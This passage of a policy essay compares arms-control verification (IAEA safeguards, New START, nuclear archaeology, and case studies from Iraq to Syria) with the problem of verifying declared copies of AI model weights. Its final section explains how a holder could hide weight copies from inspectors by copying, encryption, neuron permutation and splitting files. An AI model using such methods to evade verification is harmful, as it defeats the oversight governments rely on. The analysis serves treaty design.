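The protocol also gives inspectors *complementary access*, the right to visit places that routine inspections don't cover. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* says the usual notice is 24 hours, but can be as little as two hours in some cases. A chemical weapons inspection at an undeclared site can give the host five days. Baker writes that the IAEA investigates suspicious sites much more often under the protocol because the political obstacles are lower. States can still cover commercial secrets or restrict access to sensitive equipment, as they can under the chemical treaty.

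Inspectors may also take environmental samples. They wipe a cloth over walls and equipment, and a laboratory examines the dust for traces of nuclear material. A few microscopic particles can show the uranium's enrichment level. If a plant's operator has declared only fuel enriched to 5 percent and the laboratory finds particles at 60 percent, the operator has to explain them. The particles might come from secret enrichment or from imported second-hand equipment, so a sample often leads to further investigation. Removing every particle from a building is hard, so an operator who cleans up before a visit still risks detection.

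The IAEA now combines these findings in a yearly assessment of each state as a whole. Krawec divides the information into what the state reports, what inspectors find, and everything else, including news reports, scientific articles, satellite images and information from other governments. The IAEA's database of public sources collects new material twice a day, and analysts responsible for particular countries check the entries. Some states also volunteer trade data, such as exports of uranium ore concentrate. Baker describes tips from national intelligence agencies as a main way to find suspect sites.

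This makes it much more likely that the IAEA will notice a hidden programme. But inspectors can't put an error margin on their conclusion that a declaration is complete, as they can on an inventory difference, because nobody knows how many secret sites they have missed. They base that conclusion on many partial checks whose results don't contradict each other.

For some states, the IAEA concludes that "declared nuclear material" remained in peaceful activities, and for others that "all nuclear material" did, which it calls the *broader conclusion*. This conclusion requires both a safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, followed by an evaluation that finds no sign of undeclared material or activities. According to the European Union, the IAEA reached it for 75 states for 2025, a little over half of those with both agreements, while evaluations were still under way for the other 63.

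The number was also 75 in 2024. That year, another 31 states had safeguards agreements but no protocol in force, and the IAEA could vouch only for their declared material. It drew no conclusion for 15 more, which have reported little or no nuclear material and still had an old version of a simplified agreement. According to the IAEA, that version suspends both the duty to submit an initial report and the inspectors' right to check. The IAEA suspects few of these states of anything, but its inspectors have no sound basis for a conclusion without an initial declaration and a right to test it.

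### Missiles and bombers under START and New START

None of this applies to the warheads of the recognised nuclear powers. The most detailed declarations of nuclear forces came from two treaties between Washington and Moscow, START I (in force from 1994 to 2009) and New START (2011 to 2026).

START I and New START both required each side to list its long-range missiles, launchers and heavy bombers by base. Some items also carried a *unique identifier*, a serial number that the other side could find in the exchanged data. START I required these numbers on missiles for mobile launchers, and New START extended them to every long-range missile and heavy bomber. If inspectors at one base read the number on a missile that was listed in the data as being 2,000 kilometres away, the owner had to explain the discrepancy. Each side also notified the other when it moved or destroyed an item, so the list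 remained useful between full exchanges.

The system resembled Fetter and Garwin's proposal for tagging permitted weapons, except that the owners chose and applied the numbers themselves. A number painted on a missile is easy to copy, so the check depended on the size of the missiles, the known bases, regular inspections and satellite monitoring between visits.

Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* gives New START's limits as 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed delivery systems on each side, with two data exchanges and up to 18 inspections a year. New START counted the warheads actually mounted on each missile, whereas START I had mostly assumed a number per missile. When inspectors arrived at a missile base, the hosts told them how many warheads each deployed missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to examine.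 Covers hid the warheads' design but let the inspectors count them.

In New START, the two sides agreed to count each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry many more. This made bombers simpler to count but the total less accurate, so a side could comply with the limit of 1,550 warheads while having more than 1,550 ready for use.

New START's warhead limit excluded warheads in storage, short-range weapons and warheads awaiting dismantling. The Moscow Times (2026), citing estimates by the Federation of American Scientists, gives totals of 5,459 warheads for Russia and 5,177 for the United States. The limit covered at most about 28 percent of Russia's total and 30 percent of the United States'. The treaty didn't limit spare missiles either, although each side could inspect the other's.

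Stored warheads matter because many missiles can carry more warheads than they do. The War Zone (2026) reports that an American Trident II submarine missile can hold up to 14 warheads, depending on their type, but has often carried fewer to stay within New START. A government could therefore count its deployed warheads accurately and later add others from storage, so the count would be a poor guide to the force it could assemble in a crisis.

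Baker judges that the strongest systems for verifying these treaties had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. This record is encouraging, though it can't include violations that nobody discovered.

The record came to depend on cooperation that neither side could enforce. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* recounts that inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19. They never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sharing data, but promised to respect the main limits. The United States then withheld its own data and barred Russian inspectors, according to the NTI. By January 2025 the State Department could say only that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it by a small number. Washington could previously have used inspections and regular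 data to check.

New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia had offered to keep the treaty's main limits for another year without verification, but it received no formal American reply before the deadline. On 17 February a senior American official, Christopher Yeaw, said he knew of no informal agreement, RFE/RL reported. According to *Садитесь, тройка!* in the Russian daily Kommersant, the two countries were without an arms control treaty, a tacit understanding or talks on a new agreement for the first time since the 1970s. Washington wants China to join any new deal.

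In October 2026 the Kremlin called for urgent talks, and President Trump said he was willing to discuss nuclear disarmament with Presidents Putin and Xi the following month, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026). For now, neither Russia nor the United States has to give the other a verified list of even its deployed weapons.

### Estimating past production

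If a nuclear power declared all its plutonium, inspectors would usually find the total harder to verify than the material at a new power station. The state may have produced the plutonium over half a century, used some in tests and lost some in waste, and its old records may be incomplete or false. *Nuclear archaeology* offers a partial check by estimating past production from physical traces that remain in the reactors. Steve Fetter described the approach under that name in 1993.

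Reactors make plutonium when uranium atoms absorb neutrons, the particles that keep the nuclear reaction going. Neutrons also strike the permanent parts of the reactor. Many reactors built to make plutonium contain large blocks of graphite, which has tiny amounts of boron and other impurities. Boron has a light form, boron-10, that absorbs neutrons readily, and a heavier form, boron-11, that hardly absorbs them. As the reactor runs, the boron-10 gradually disappears while the boron-11 remains.

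The ratio of the two forms therefore shows how many neutrons have passed through that part of the graphite. Because the natural ratio is known, inspectors don't need to know how much boron the block originally contained. If the ratio has fallen to half its natural value in one block and to a quarter in another, the second block has had twice the exposure of the first. After long exposures, when almost all the boron-10 is gone, researchers can use other impurities that change more slowly, such as titanium.

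To estimate how much plutonium a reactor has produced, researchers take small graphite samples from different parts of its core and calculate the neutron exposure at each point. A computer model of the reactor then converts these exposures into plutonium production and estimates production between the sampled points. Researchers at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, who developed this method and tried it on a British power reactor, report errors of a few percent.

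Whether a 5 percent error is acceptable depends on the size of the programme. On 40 kilograms of plutonium, it is 2 kilograms, a quarter of a significant quantity. On 100 tonnes, roughly what American military reactors produced, it is 5 tonnes, or 625 significant quantities. The method could expose a large falsehood in a declaration of that size, but a state could hide enough plutonium for hundreds of bombs within the error.

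Inspectors also need access to the core before anyone dismantles the reactor or replaces the parts that hold the evidence. The estimate shows how much plutonium the reactor made but not where it is now. To compare the estimate with a declared stock, inspectors must subtract material used in tests, lost in processing, discarded as waste or sent abroad, and each of those figures is uncertain. For highly enriched uranium, inspectors instead examine the uranium left over from enrichment plants to determine whether the plants were making reactor fuel or weapons material. In both cases, they can estimate production only at sites they know about and can enter.

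## What happened when states' declarations were tested

Since 1991, inspectors have had reason to doubt at least eight states' declarations, four nuclear and four chemical. In most cases, the state had described the items it listed largely accurately, and the dispute was over what it had left out.

### South Africa

In October 1991, three months after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, South Africa gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material, including highly enriched uranium, as the treaty required. It didn't disclose that it had built six nuclear bombs and taken them apart shortly before joining, and the treaty didn't require it to.

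The IAEA had doubts about South Africa's declaration of highly enriched uranium. A small enrichment plant at Valindaba had run for more than a decade without inspectors, and an early calculation suggested that it could have made more than South Africa had declared. The calculation relies on the fact that enrichment only separates isotopes, so all the uranium-235 that enters a plant must leave it in either the product or the waste, known as tails.

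If a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, containing 711 kilograms of uranium-235, and its tails contain 459 kilograms, the other 252 kilograms must be in the product. That would be about 280 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. This estimate is very sensitive to the concentration of uranium-235 in the tails. If it is 0.45 percent instead of 0.46 percent, the product contains another 10 kilograms of uranium-235, or two fifths of a significant quantity.

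Inspectors narrowed the uncertainty with the plant's daily operating records, which showed when the equipment had run. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about the bombs. Inspectors then checked the records of the uranium put into the bombs and later removed, visited the former weapons workshops, and watched South Africa make its test shafts in the Kalahari desert unusable.

In September 1993, almost two years after the declaration, the IAEA reported that it had found no sign of missing material. It didn't reach its broader conclusion, that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use, until 2010.

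No other state with a secret weapons programme has done as well in such a test, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The government wanted inspectors to believe it and let them go wherever they asked. It had shredded most of the documents on the bombs' design but had kept its production records.

### North Korea

North Korea's first declaration, in May 1992, included about 90 grams of plutonium. North Korea said it had separated this plutonium on a single occasion, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods at its Yongbyon nuclear site.

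The inspectors' samples contradicted that history. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the reprocessing took place. About 5 percent of the plutonium-241 decays in one year, and about 14 percent in three years. Samples from Yongbyon pointed to separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium traces in the waste also differed in composition from the plutonium North Korea had presented.

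American satellite photographs then revealed two sites that seemed to hold undeclared waste, one of them disguised with soil and trees. Measurements there might have shown how much plutonium was missing. In February 1993, nine months after the declaration, IAEA head Hans Blix requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the treaty.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor without letting inspectors set aside the ones they needed to reconstruct the reactor's history. A deal with the United States later that year froze the plants until 2002. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA's samples had exposed the 1992 declaration as false within months, but they only showed when North Korea had separated plutonium.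 The IAEA never established how much plutonium the declaration had omitted.

### Iraq

After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it in April 1991 to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles within 15 days. Inspectors were then to remove or destroy everything the resolution banned, or supervise its destruction. The IAEA handled the nuclear part, and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, handled the rest. Iraq declared thousands of chemical munitions and about 50 missiles, but it denied having biological weapons and didn't mention its uranium enrichment programme.

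The enrichment programme was discovered within three months. A defector described the machines, and in June inspectors photographed lorries carrying them away from a military site while Iraqi guards fired over the inspectors' heads. Iraq admitted the programme in July. In September inspectors in Baghdad found documents on bomb design, and Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for four days to try to get the documents back.

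Iraq's biological weapons took four years to expose. The first solid evidence came from trade records, which showed that suppliers had sold Iraq about 39 tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient for bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. UNSCOM couldn't account for about 17 tonnes of it. In July 1995 Iraq admitted to making biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, President Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with these agents, and led inspectors to a chicken farm containing more than half a million pages of documents.

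Iraq made it very hard to show what had become of the weapons it left out of its April 1991 declaration. That summer, it secretly destroyed much of this undeclared stock without the supervision that the Security Council required. In March 1992 it admitted destroying missiles and chemical munitions, but it did not admit destroying biological weapons until 1995. Iraq said it had kept few records of the destruction and had destroyed many older documents.

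UNSCOM therefore had to reconstruct the stock with a calculation much like the nuclear material balance:

weapons left = made + imported − used − destroyed

Inspectors could account for 817 of the 819 Scud missiles that Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union. Supply records gave the total, and other records showed how many Iraq had fired or used up in tests. Inspectors also dug up the remains of the missiles Iraq had blown up in secret and counted the engines.

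The chemical bombs were harder to account for, because inspectors couldn't establish how many Iraq had used. Iraq said it had used 19,500 in its war with Iran in the 1980s. In 1998 an inspector found an Iraqi air force document recording 13,000 dropped between 1983 and 1988. If the document was complete, 6,500 bombs containing about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were missing. If it omitted some units or missions, perhaps none were missing. Iraqi officials immediately took the document back from the inspector and didn't hand it over until late 2002, which weakened their case.

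The biological agents were even harder to account for. Iraq declared 157 bombs filled with them, and by March 2003 inspectors had dug up the remains of roughly 130. It also declared about 8,500 litres of anthrax, but inspectors thought it had the equipment and growth medium to make considerably more. Iraq said workers had treated the anthrax with chemicals and poured it onto the ground. Soil samples could confirm that anthrax had been dumped there, but not how much.

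Hussein Kamel told UNSCOM in 1995 that he had ordered all these weapons destroyed. Inspectors could check what he said about the programmes' existence because it led them to papers, buildings and equipment, but they had no comparable way to check that the weapons were gone.

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and returned in November 2002, after the Security Council gave Iraq a final chance to make a full declaration. Iraq submitted about 12,000 pages, much of it old material, and later named more than 80 people it said had taken part in the 1991 destruction. Blix, now head of the UN inspectors for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, warned the Council against assuming that weapons existed merely because nobody could account for them, though he didn't rule out that they did. The American and British governments were convinced that Iraq had such weapons, and invaded in March 2003.

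The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, found no stockpile. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stock in 1991, and it found no credible sign that production had resumed. Over the following years, soldiers found thousands of old chemical shells and rockets made before 1991, many of them corroded and unusable. Iraq's last declaration was therefore incomplete in its details but right on the main question, which took 12 years and an invasion to settle.

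UNSCOM supervised the disposal of 690 tonnes of chemical agent and more than 38,000 munitions, which caused little argument because UNSCOM had its own counts as evidence. Iraq had only its word to support its claims about the weapons it had destroyed in secret, and that was hard to trust after four years of false denials about biological weapons. Saddam told American interrogators after his capture that he had feared looking weak to Iran, which gave him a reason to leave some doubt.

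Inspectors' ability to check a declaration also depended on the type of weapon. They can count missile engines years after an explosion, but anthrax that has been poured out leaves only traces, and a deleted file leaves even less.

### Iran

Iran's case is different because inspectors had measured most of the material in dispute before they lost track of it. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (June 2026), Iran had an estimated 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025. The most sensitive part was 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 percent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms. At 60 percent, the 440.9 kilograms contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

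Iran's declaration was in doubt before June 2025. Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and the IAEA had unanswered questions about undeclared material at several places. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan.

Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. By the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. As a result, the IAEA lists the new plant as a declared facility but doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but a senior diplomat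 said its location and condition remained unknown.

Since then, the IAEA has had to watch most of Iran's nuclear sites from a distance. Early in 2026, it saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite photographs of the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20 and 60 percent. The photographs couldn't show what the vehicles were carrying. The stock enriched to 60 percent would fit into roughly 20 cylinders the size of diving tanks, so a few lorries could have moved it. The IAEA asked to check the tunnels, and Iran refused.

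The IAEA's latest report, dated 13 November 2026, records little progress. Inspectors can't locate the 440.9 kilograms or another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The IAEA can't conclude that Iran hasn't diverted declared material from peaceful use. The Iranian news site Tabnak (2026), which published a Persian text of the report, correctly points out that this doesn't prove diversion. Blix gave a similar warning about Iraq. Five days after the report, IAEA head Rafael Grossi told reporters that he couldn't say where the material was or what had happened to it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi: We Do Not Know Where Iran's Nuclear Material Is* (2026).

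Several attempts to restore access have failed. Iran and the IAEA agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. In June, according to Tabnak's text, the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that provided for diluting the enriched uranium in Iran under IAEA supervision, but President Trump declared it over three weeks later. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

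Iran has let inspectors into its power station at Bushehr but says it can't resume normal inspections while under threat of attack. Its deputy foreign minister suggested that the IAEA wanted to see the damaged plants to assess how well American weapons had worked, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Whether or not he is right, a state that expects an attack has a reason not to disclose where its most valuable material is.

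Even with access, inspectors might not be able to account for all of the uranium, because the bombing may have buried or scattered some of it. If they found less than 440.9 kilograms, Iran could blame the bombing, but that might be as hard to prove as Iraq's account of its anthrax.

### Albania

Albania belonged to the Chemical Weapons Convention from its start in 1997 and at first declared no stockpile, but it had about 16 tonnes of chemical agent, mostly mustard, in a bunker in the hills near Tirana. Albania's communist government had acquired the agent, apparently from China in the 1970s, and later officials lost track of it.

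The Albanian authorities found the containers themselves and declared them in March 2003, almost six years after the Convention took effect. Albania finished destroying the stock in July 2007 with American money and equipment, becoming the first member to eliminate everything it had declared. Nobody had accused Albania of hiding weapons, and it seems to have made an honest mistake, but no inspector had noticed that its original declaration omitted 16 tonnes.

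### Libya

Libya joined the Convention in early 2004, after Muammar Gaddafi agreed with the United States and Britain to give up his weapons programmes. It declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent, more than 3,500 empty aerial bombs, and a large quantity of chemical weapon ingredients. It crushed the bombs within weeks and had destroyed about half of the mustard agent by February 2011.

Libya's declaration omitted several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard agent and a small number of filled bombs. The new government reported these weapons in November 2011, a month after rebels killed Gaddafi. By then, OPCW inspectors had been visiting Libya for seven years, and British and American experts had visited its weapons sites before it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors checked the shells in January 2012 at Ruwagha, the desert depot that also held the declared mustard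 agent.

Libya finished destroying its filled munitions and mustard agent in January 2014. The remaining chemical ingredients were shipped out in 2016 for destruction in Germany. Gaddafi had admitted to most of his chemical programme, which probably made the rest of his declaration seem more credible than it was.

### Syria

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,000 people by American estimates. Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons* reports that Syria was under pressure from Russia and the United States and wanted to avert American air strikes. It declared 27 production facilities and, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The declared chemicals left the country in 2014 for destruction,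 and inspectors later verified that all 27 facilities had been destroyed.

Inspectors began finding gaps in Syria's declaration almost at once. *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (OPCW, May 2026) lists 26 issues that OPCW staff have raised since 2014, seven of which they have settled. The other 19 involve potentially large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria either didn't declare or hasn't let inspectors verify.

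Attacks after 2014 provided further evidence that Syria's declaration was incomplete. OPCW investigators concluded that President Bashar al-Assad's forces had used sarin in March 2017, three years after the declared stock had left the country. In 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used in three attacks in March 2017. Syria didn't do so, and the OPCW's members suspended its voting rights in 2021.

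Inspectors therefore had strong evidence that the declaration was incomplete but still couldn't find the missing weapons. That changed after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new government let inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW now had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in the chemical weapons programme. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 locations, taken 19 samples and interviewed former weapons experts. Samples from rotting barrels in the ground contained two chemical warfare agents. The government also handed over 37 sealed boxes of documents.

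In May 2026, more than 12 years after Syria's declaration, inspectors found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals and equipment, at several sites in northern and central Syria. According to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* (2026), Syria's representative at the OPCW said the finds included more than 70 munitions, as well as ingredients for sarin.

Syria corrected its declaration in June, adding a production facility, two storage sites and the munitions, and regained its rights in July. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. Defence24 notes that the bombs were empty, so their destruction was less significant than some headlines suggested.

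The search continues. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, OPCW head Sabrina Dallafior told member states in November 2026 that a team had just found what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

The new government can't easily write a complete declaration of a programme that its predecessor hid. Its foreign minister says that Assad's officials concealed or destroyed records, and land mines block some sites. Evidence can also still disappear. The army is investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders vanished from a site near Aleppo after the OPCW received a report about them.

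### Russia

Russia declared a chemical weapons stockpile of almost 40,000 tonnes and destroyed the last of it in September 2017. The declaration did not include the Novichoks, a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in the 1970s and 1980s.

In March 2018, about five months after the announcement that Russia's stock was gone, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok in Salisbury, England. Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the poison. In 2020, laboratories in several countries found a nerve agent from the same family in samples from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Britain and its allies blamed the Russian state for both attacks. Russia denies responsibility and says it has no such programme.

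Governments had a warning in 1992, when Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, helped expose it in a Moscow newspaper before the Convention opened for signature. The authorities jailed him and later dropped the case. Russia joined the Convention in 1997 without declaring these agents, and more than 20 years passed before the Salisbury samples provided physical evidence.

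It is less clear how much Russia left out of its declaration. The poisonings don't prove that it has a large hidden stockpile, because an assassin needs only a tiny amount of nerve agent, which a laboratory could make for the purpose. The Convention also lets members make small quantities of toxic chemicals for research into protection against them. Until 2020 the Novichoks weren't on the Convention's lists of controlled chemicals, although it bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon. Western governments imposed sanctions, but no inspectors have searched Russian laboratories for the agents, and the dispute continues.

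### What exposed the gaps

| Case | What was missing or in doubt | What exposed or clarified it | Time after the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Possible missing uranium; inspectors found none | Operating records, the government's own disclosure and open access | Almost 2 years to resolve |
| North Korea | Earlier and later plutonium separation | Samples, then satellite intelligence | Under a year |
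| Iraq, nuclear | Uranium enrichment programme | A defector, inspectors' photographs and documents | 3 months |
| Iraq, biological | Entire programme | Trade records, a defector and documents | 4 years |
| Iran | Location of declared uranium and of one plant | Loss of access after the bombing | Unresolved after 17 months |
| Albania | 16 tonnes of chemical agent | The government's own discovery | Almost 6 years |
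| Libya | Filled shells and bombs | Change of government | Almost 8 years |
| Syria | Munitions, chemicals and sites | Samples and later attacks, then a change of government, documents and witnesses | Doubts within about a year; munitions after more than 12 years |
| Russia | Novichok nerve agents | An insider's disclosure, then samples after poisonings | More than 20 years |

Samples gave quick results in North Korea because inspectors could enter the building where the work had taken place. Sampling was less useful for finding stocks at unknown locations. The hidden chemical stocks in Albania, Libya and Syria were discovered only with the help of each country's own authorities, and in Libya and Syria those authorities had first replaced the people responsible for the declaration. Insiders and documents would be just as useful against a state hiding copies of an AI model, but model weights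 leave no physical residue for a laboratory to analyse.

North Korea, Iraq, Albania, Libya and Syria all submitted declarations that later proved incomplete, but these cases don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many omissions remain undiscovered. The historical record would look the same whether no other state has done this, which would make the rate 100 percent, or another 15 have hidden stocks that nobody has found, which would make it 25 percent.

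The delays in the table have the same bias because stores that are still hidden have no discovery date, so the true average could be much longer. The table also includes only methods that worked, often in countries that had lost a war or overthrown their government. If Gaddafi had stayed in power, Libya's declaration might still appear complete.

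## Why completeness is harder to check for weights than for material

Albania's forgotten mustard agent was all in one bunker, so anyone who opened that bunker would have found it. A state can keep model weights in a data centre, with one copy in an embassy and another on a drive in someone's pocket, and each copy works as well as the original. This gives a dishonest holder several advantages that no owner of nerve agent or plutonium has had. Most of these advantages are greatest while the file is in storage and shrink once somebody wants to use it.

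### Books that balance either way

Nuclear accounting relies on conservation of material. If a thief takes a kilogram of plutonium, the plant is a kilogram short. Measurement errors may hide the shortfall, but better instruments would make it easier to detect.

Copying a file leaves the original in place. Suppose a company declares 12 copies of a model and an employee secretly makes a thirteenth. Inspectors will still find the 12 declared copies, all with the right identifying code. The inventory difference is zero whether or not the thirteenth copy exists, so inspectors can't use it to detect the extra copy, however carefully they count.

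Copying is also fast. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters (weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. Copying it takes 840 seconds, or 14 minutes, at 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed in a data centre. Over a home connection at 100 megabits per second, it would take almost a day. A state may get five days' warning before a chemical weapons challenge inspection, which would be long enough to copy the file about 500 times over the faster link.

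Even the opening stock is uncertain. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) points out that ordinary training already creates many copies of the weights. Developers spread these copies over different chips and save snapshots along the way. An inspector therefore cannot start counting from an early moment when exactly one copy exists.

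The argument assumes that the person making the copy can read the file. If the weights never left sealed hardware, taking a copy would mean breaking into it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a promising version in which strong security keeps the weights inside a data centre that inspectors watch closely. This should work better against an outside thief than against the developer. Attackers can sometimes reconstruct data from side effects of a computation, such as a chip's power use, and Barnett expects this to be much easier for a developer on its own machines than for an outsider.

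### One copy is enough

A state that hides 80 grams of plutonium has a hundredth of what it needs for a bomb, while one that hides 800 kilograms has enough for about a hundred. Inspectors can therefore tolerate small errors. With weights, a single complete copy gives the holder nearly everything that more copies would. A declaration that lists 999 of 1,000 copies is 99.9 percent complete, but it fails if it is meant to show that nobody outside the listed sites has the model.

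How much a missing copy matters depends on what the treaty is for. If governments want to limit how widely a rival uses a model, one hidden copy on a couple of servers may matter as little as a few hidden tanks. If they fear a single dangerous answer, such as working instructions for making a pathogen, even one hidden copy is too many. Barnett argues that a successful agreement on this second kind of model would most likely have to prevent its training. Containing it afterwards would mean watching every small group of chips that could run it.

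### Nothing to sample

Inspectors could use the americium in North Korea's plutonium to date its separation, and nobody at Yongbyon could alter that evidence. Copying model weights, by contrast, creates no waste and needs no special building. The computer may log the copying, but its owner usually controls the log.

Baker and colleagues compare the resources used in AI by the size of their physical footprint and by how specific they are to large-scale AI. High-end chips rate well on both measures, which makes them suitable for accounting. Training data and algorithms have small footprints. Finished weights are closer to data than to chips, because a drive that holds a model looks and weighs the same as one that holds films.

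Weapons inspectors have often been able to check what a country holds with an instrument. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which looked alike from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. The paper's main concern is that no comparable measurement can reveal dangerous behaviour in an AI system, but there is also none that can reveal undeclared weights on a drive in a drawer.

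The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter might produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) places a big AI training cluster somewhere between the two. A storage server that may hold model weights is harder to check than a fermenter, which has to run before it makes anything dangerous and leaves traces when it does.

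People who copy a model may still leave evidence, such as an email about the copy or an invoice for storage. Documents and trade records helped expose Iraq's biological weapons programme, but someone copying a model does not need to import supplies such as growth medium, and may need only a drive from a shop.

### What deletion proves

An inspector who watches a shell go into a furnace knows that there is one fewer shell. If a company deletes 12 copies of a model and shreds the drives, the inspector knows that those 12 are gone but not whether fewer copies exist overall, because the company may have made others.

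*Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020) describes this limit for a person, Bob, who receives an encrypted message and later certifies that he has deleted it. With ordinary data, the certificate can show at most that Bob deleted one copy, since he may have kept another to read when he learns the key. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) likewise notes that a dishonest company storing encrypted files for its customers can always copy them without anyone noticing.

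*Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (2019) compares the problem to a locked safe. Someone who returns the safe without ever having had the key can no longer get the contents, but someone who returns a file can keep an identical copy. The paper's solution relies on quantum states, which generally can't be copied, so it can't retrieve copies of weights that already exist as ordinary files.

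Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. Even a government that had deleted every copy might be unable to convince anyone. Iraq was in a similar position after destroying weapons without witnesses, although inspectors could at least dig up its missile engines. Barnett would keep watching any developer of a dangerous model, including what the developer runs on its chips, but concedes that the weights may have left before monitoring began.

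Deleting weights in front of witnesses is still useful because it removes copies that a thief could have stolen. It also commits the owner to the claim that it has no copies left, so any copy found later is evidence of a violation, just as a single untagged tank would be under Fetter and Garwin's tagging scheme.

### Altered and encrypted copies

Inspectors can add up the uranium-235 in a stockpile whether the uranium is in powder, pellets or acid. Model weights have no such constant ingredient for inspectors to measure. The slightest change to a weights file changes its identifying code, so a holder can make a copy that matches nothing on the declared list without making the model noticeably worse.

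Rounding each weight to fewer digits, or training the model for another hour, would change its file and the identifying code computed from that file. The holder can also do this without affecting how the model behaves. In a typical layer, the internal units have no natural order, so someone can swap two of them, along with the weights leading into and out of each, and the model will calculate the same thing apart from tiny rounding differences. Ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, each giving a different file and code, and large models have thousands of units in each of many layers.

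*VRMaaS* (2026) shows how strict such codes have to be for other purposes. It proposes a way for a company to prove that it used its registered model to score a piece of text, without revealing the model. The label of each registered weight includes the form of rounding, so a proof made with a differently rounded version wouldn't fit the registration. A customer who wants to know exactly which version scored the text needs this strictness, but it is a weakness in a search, because inspectors who look for a registered code will miss every version that differs from it.

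Some altered copies are really new models. Ansari cites an estimate that fine-tuning a model with extra training typically takes less than 1 percent of the original training compute, which makes it too common for regulators to track. A developer can also use the answers of a large model it never releases to train a smaller one with comparable abilities, a technique called distillation. Whatever a treaty required owners to list, inspectors would mostly depend on them to say where each model came from.

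Altering a model's weights prevents an exact match with the original, but a copy with rounded weights still gives nearly the same answers to the same questions. Inspectors who find such a copy and can run it therefore have a fair chance of recognising it, though encryption can prevent them from finding it.

Without the key, a well-encrypted file looks like random data. In a data centre storing 100 petabytes of encrypted backups and customer files, the 1.05-terabyte model would make up about one part in 95,000, and nothing would distinguish it from the rest. The operator may really be unable to open its customers' files. The key to the model might be only 32 bytes long, short enough to write on a slip of paper.

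A holder could generate a random file as large as the model, combine the two bit by bit, delete the original, and send the random file to one country and the combined file to another. Either file alone is noise, but anyone with both can recover the model exactly. A treaty would have to specify which country counts as holding the model, or whether both do.

Encryption hides a model well only in storage. The chips that run the model need the decrypted weights, so a holder who wants to use it has to load it onto machines that inspectors might find.

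### What a clean inspection is worth

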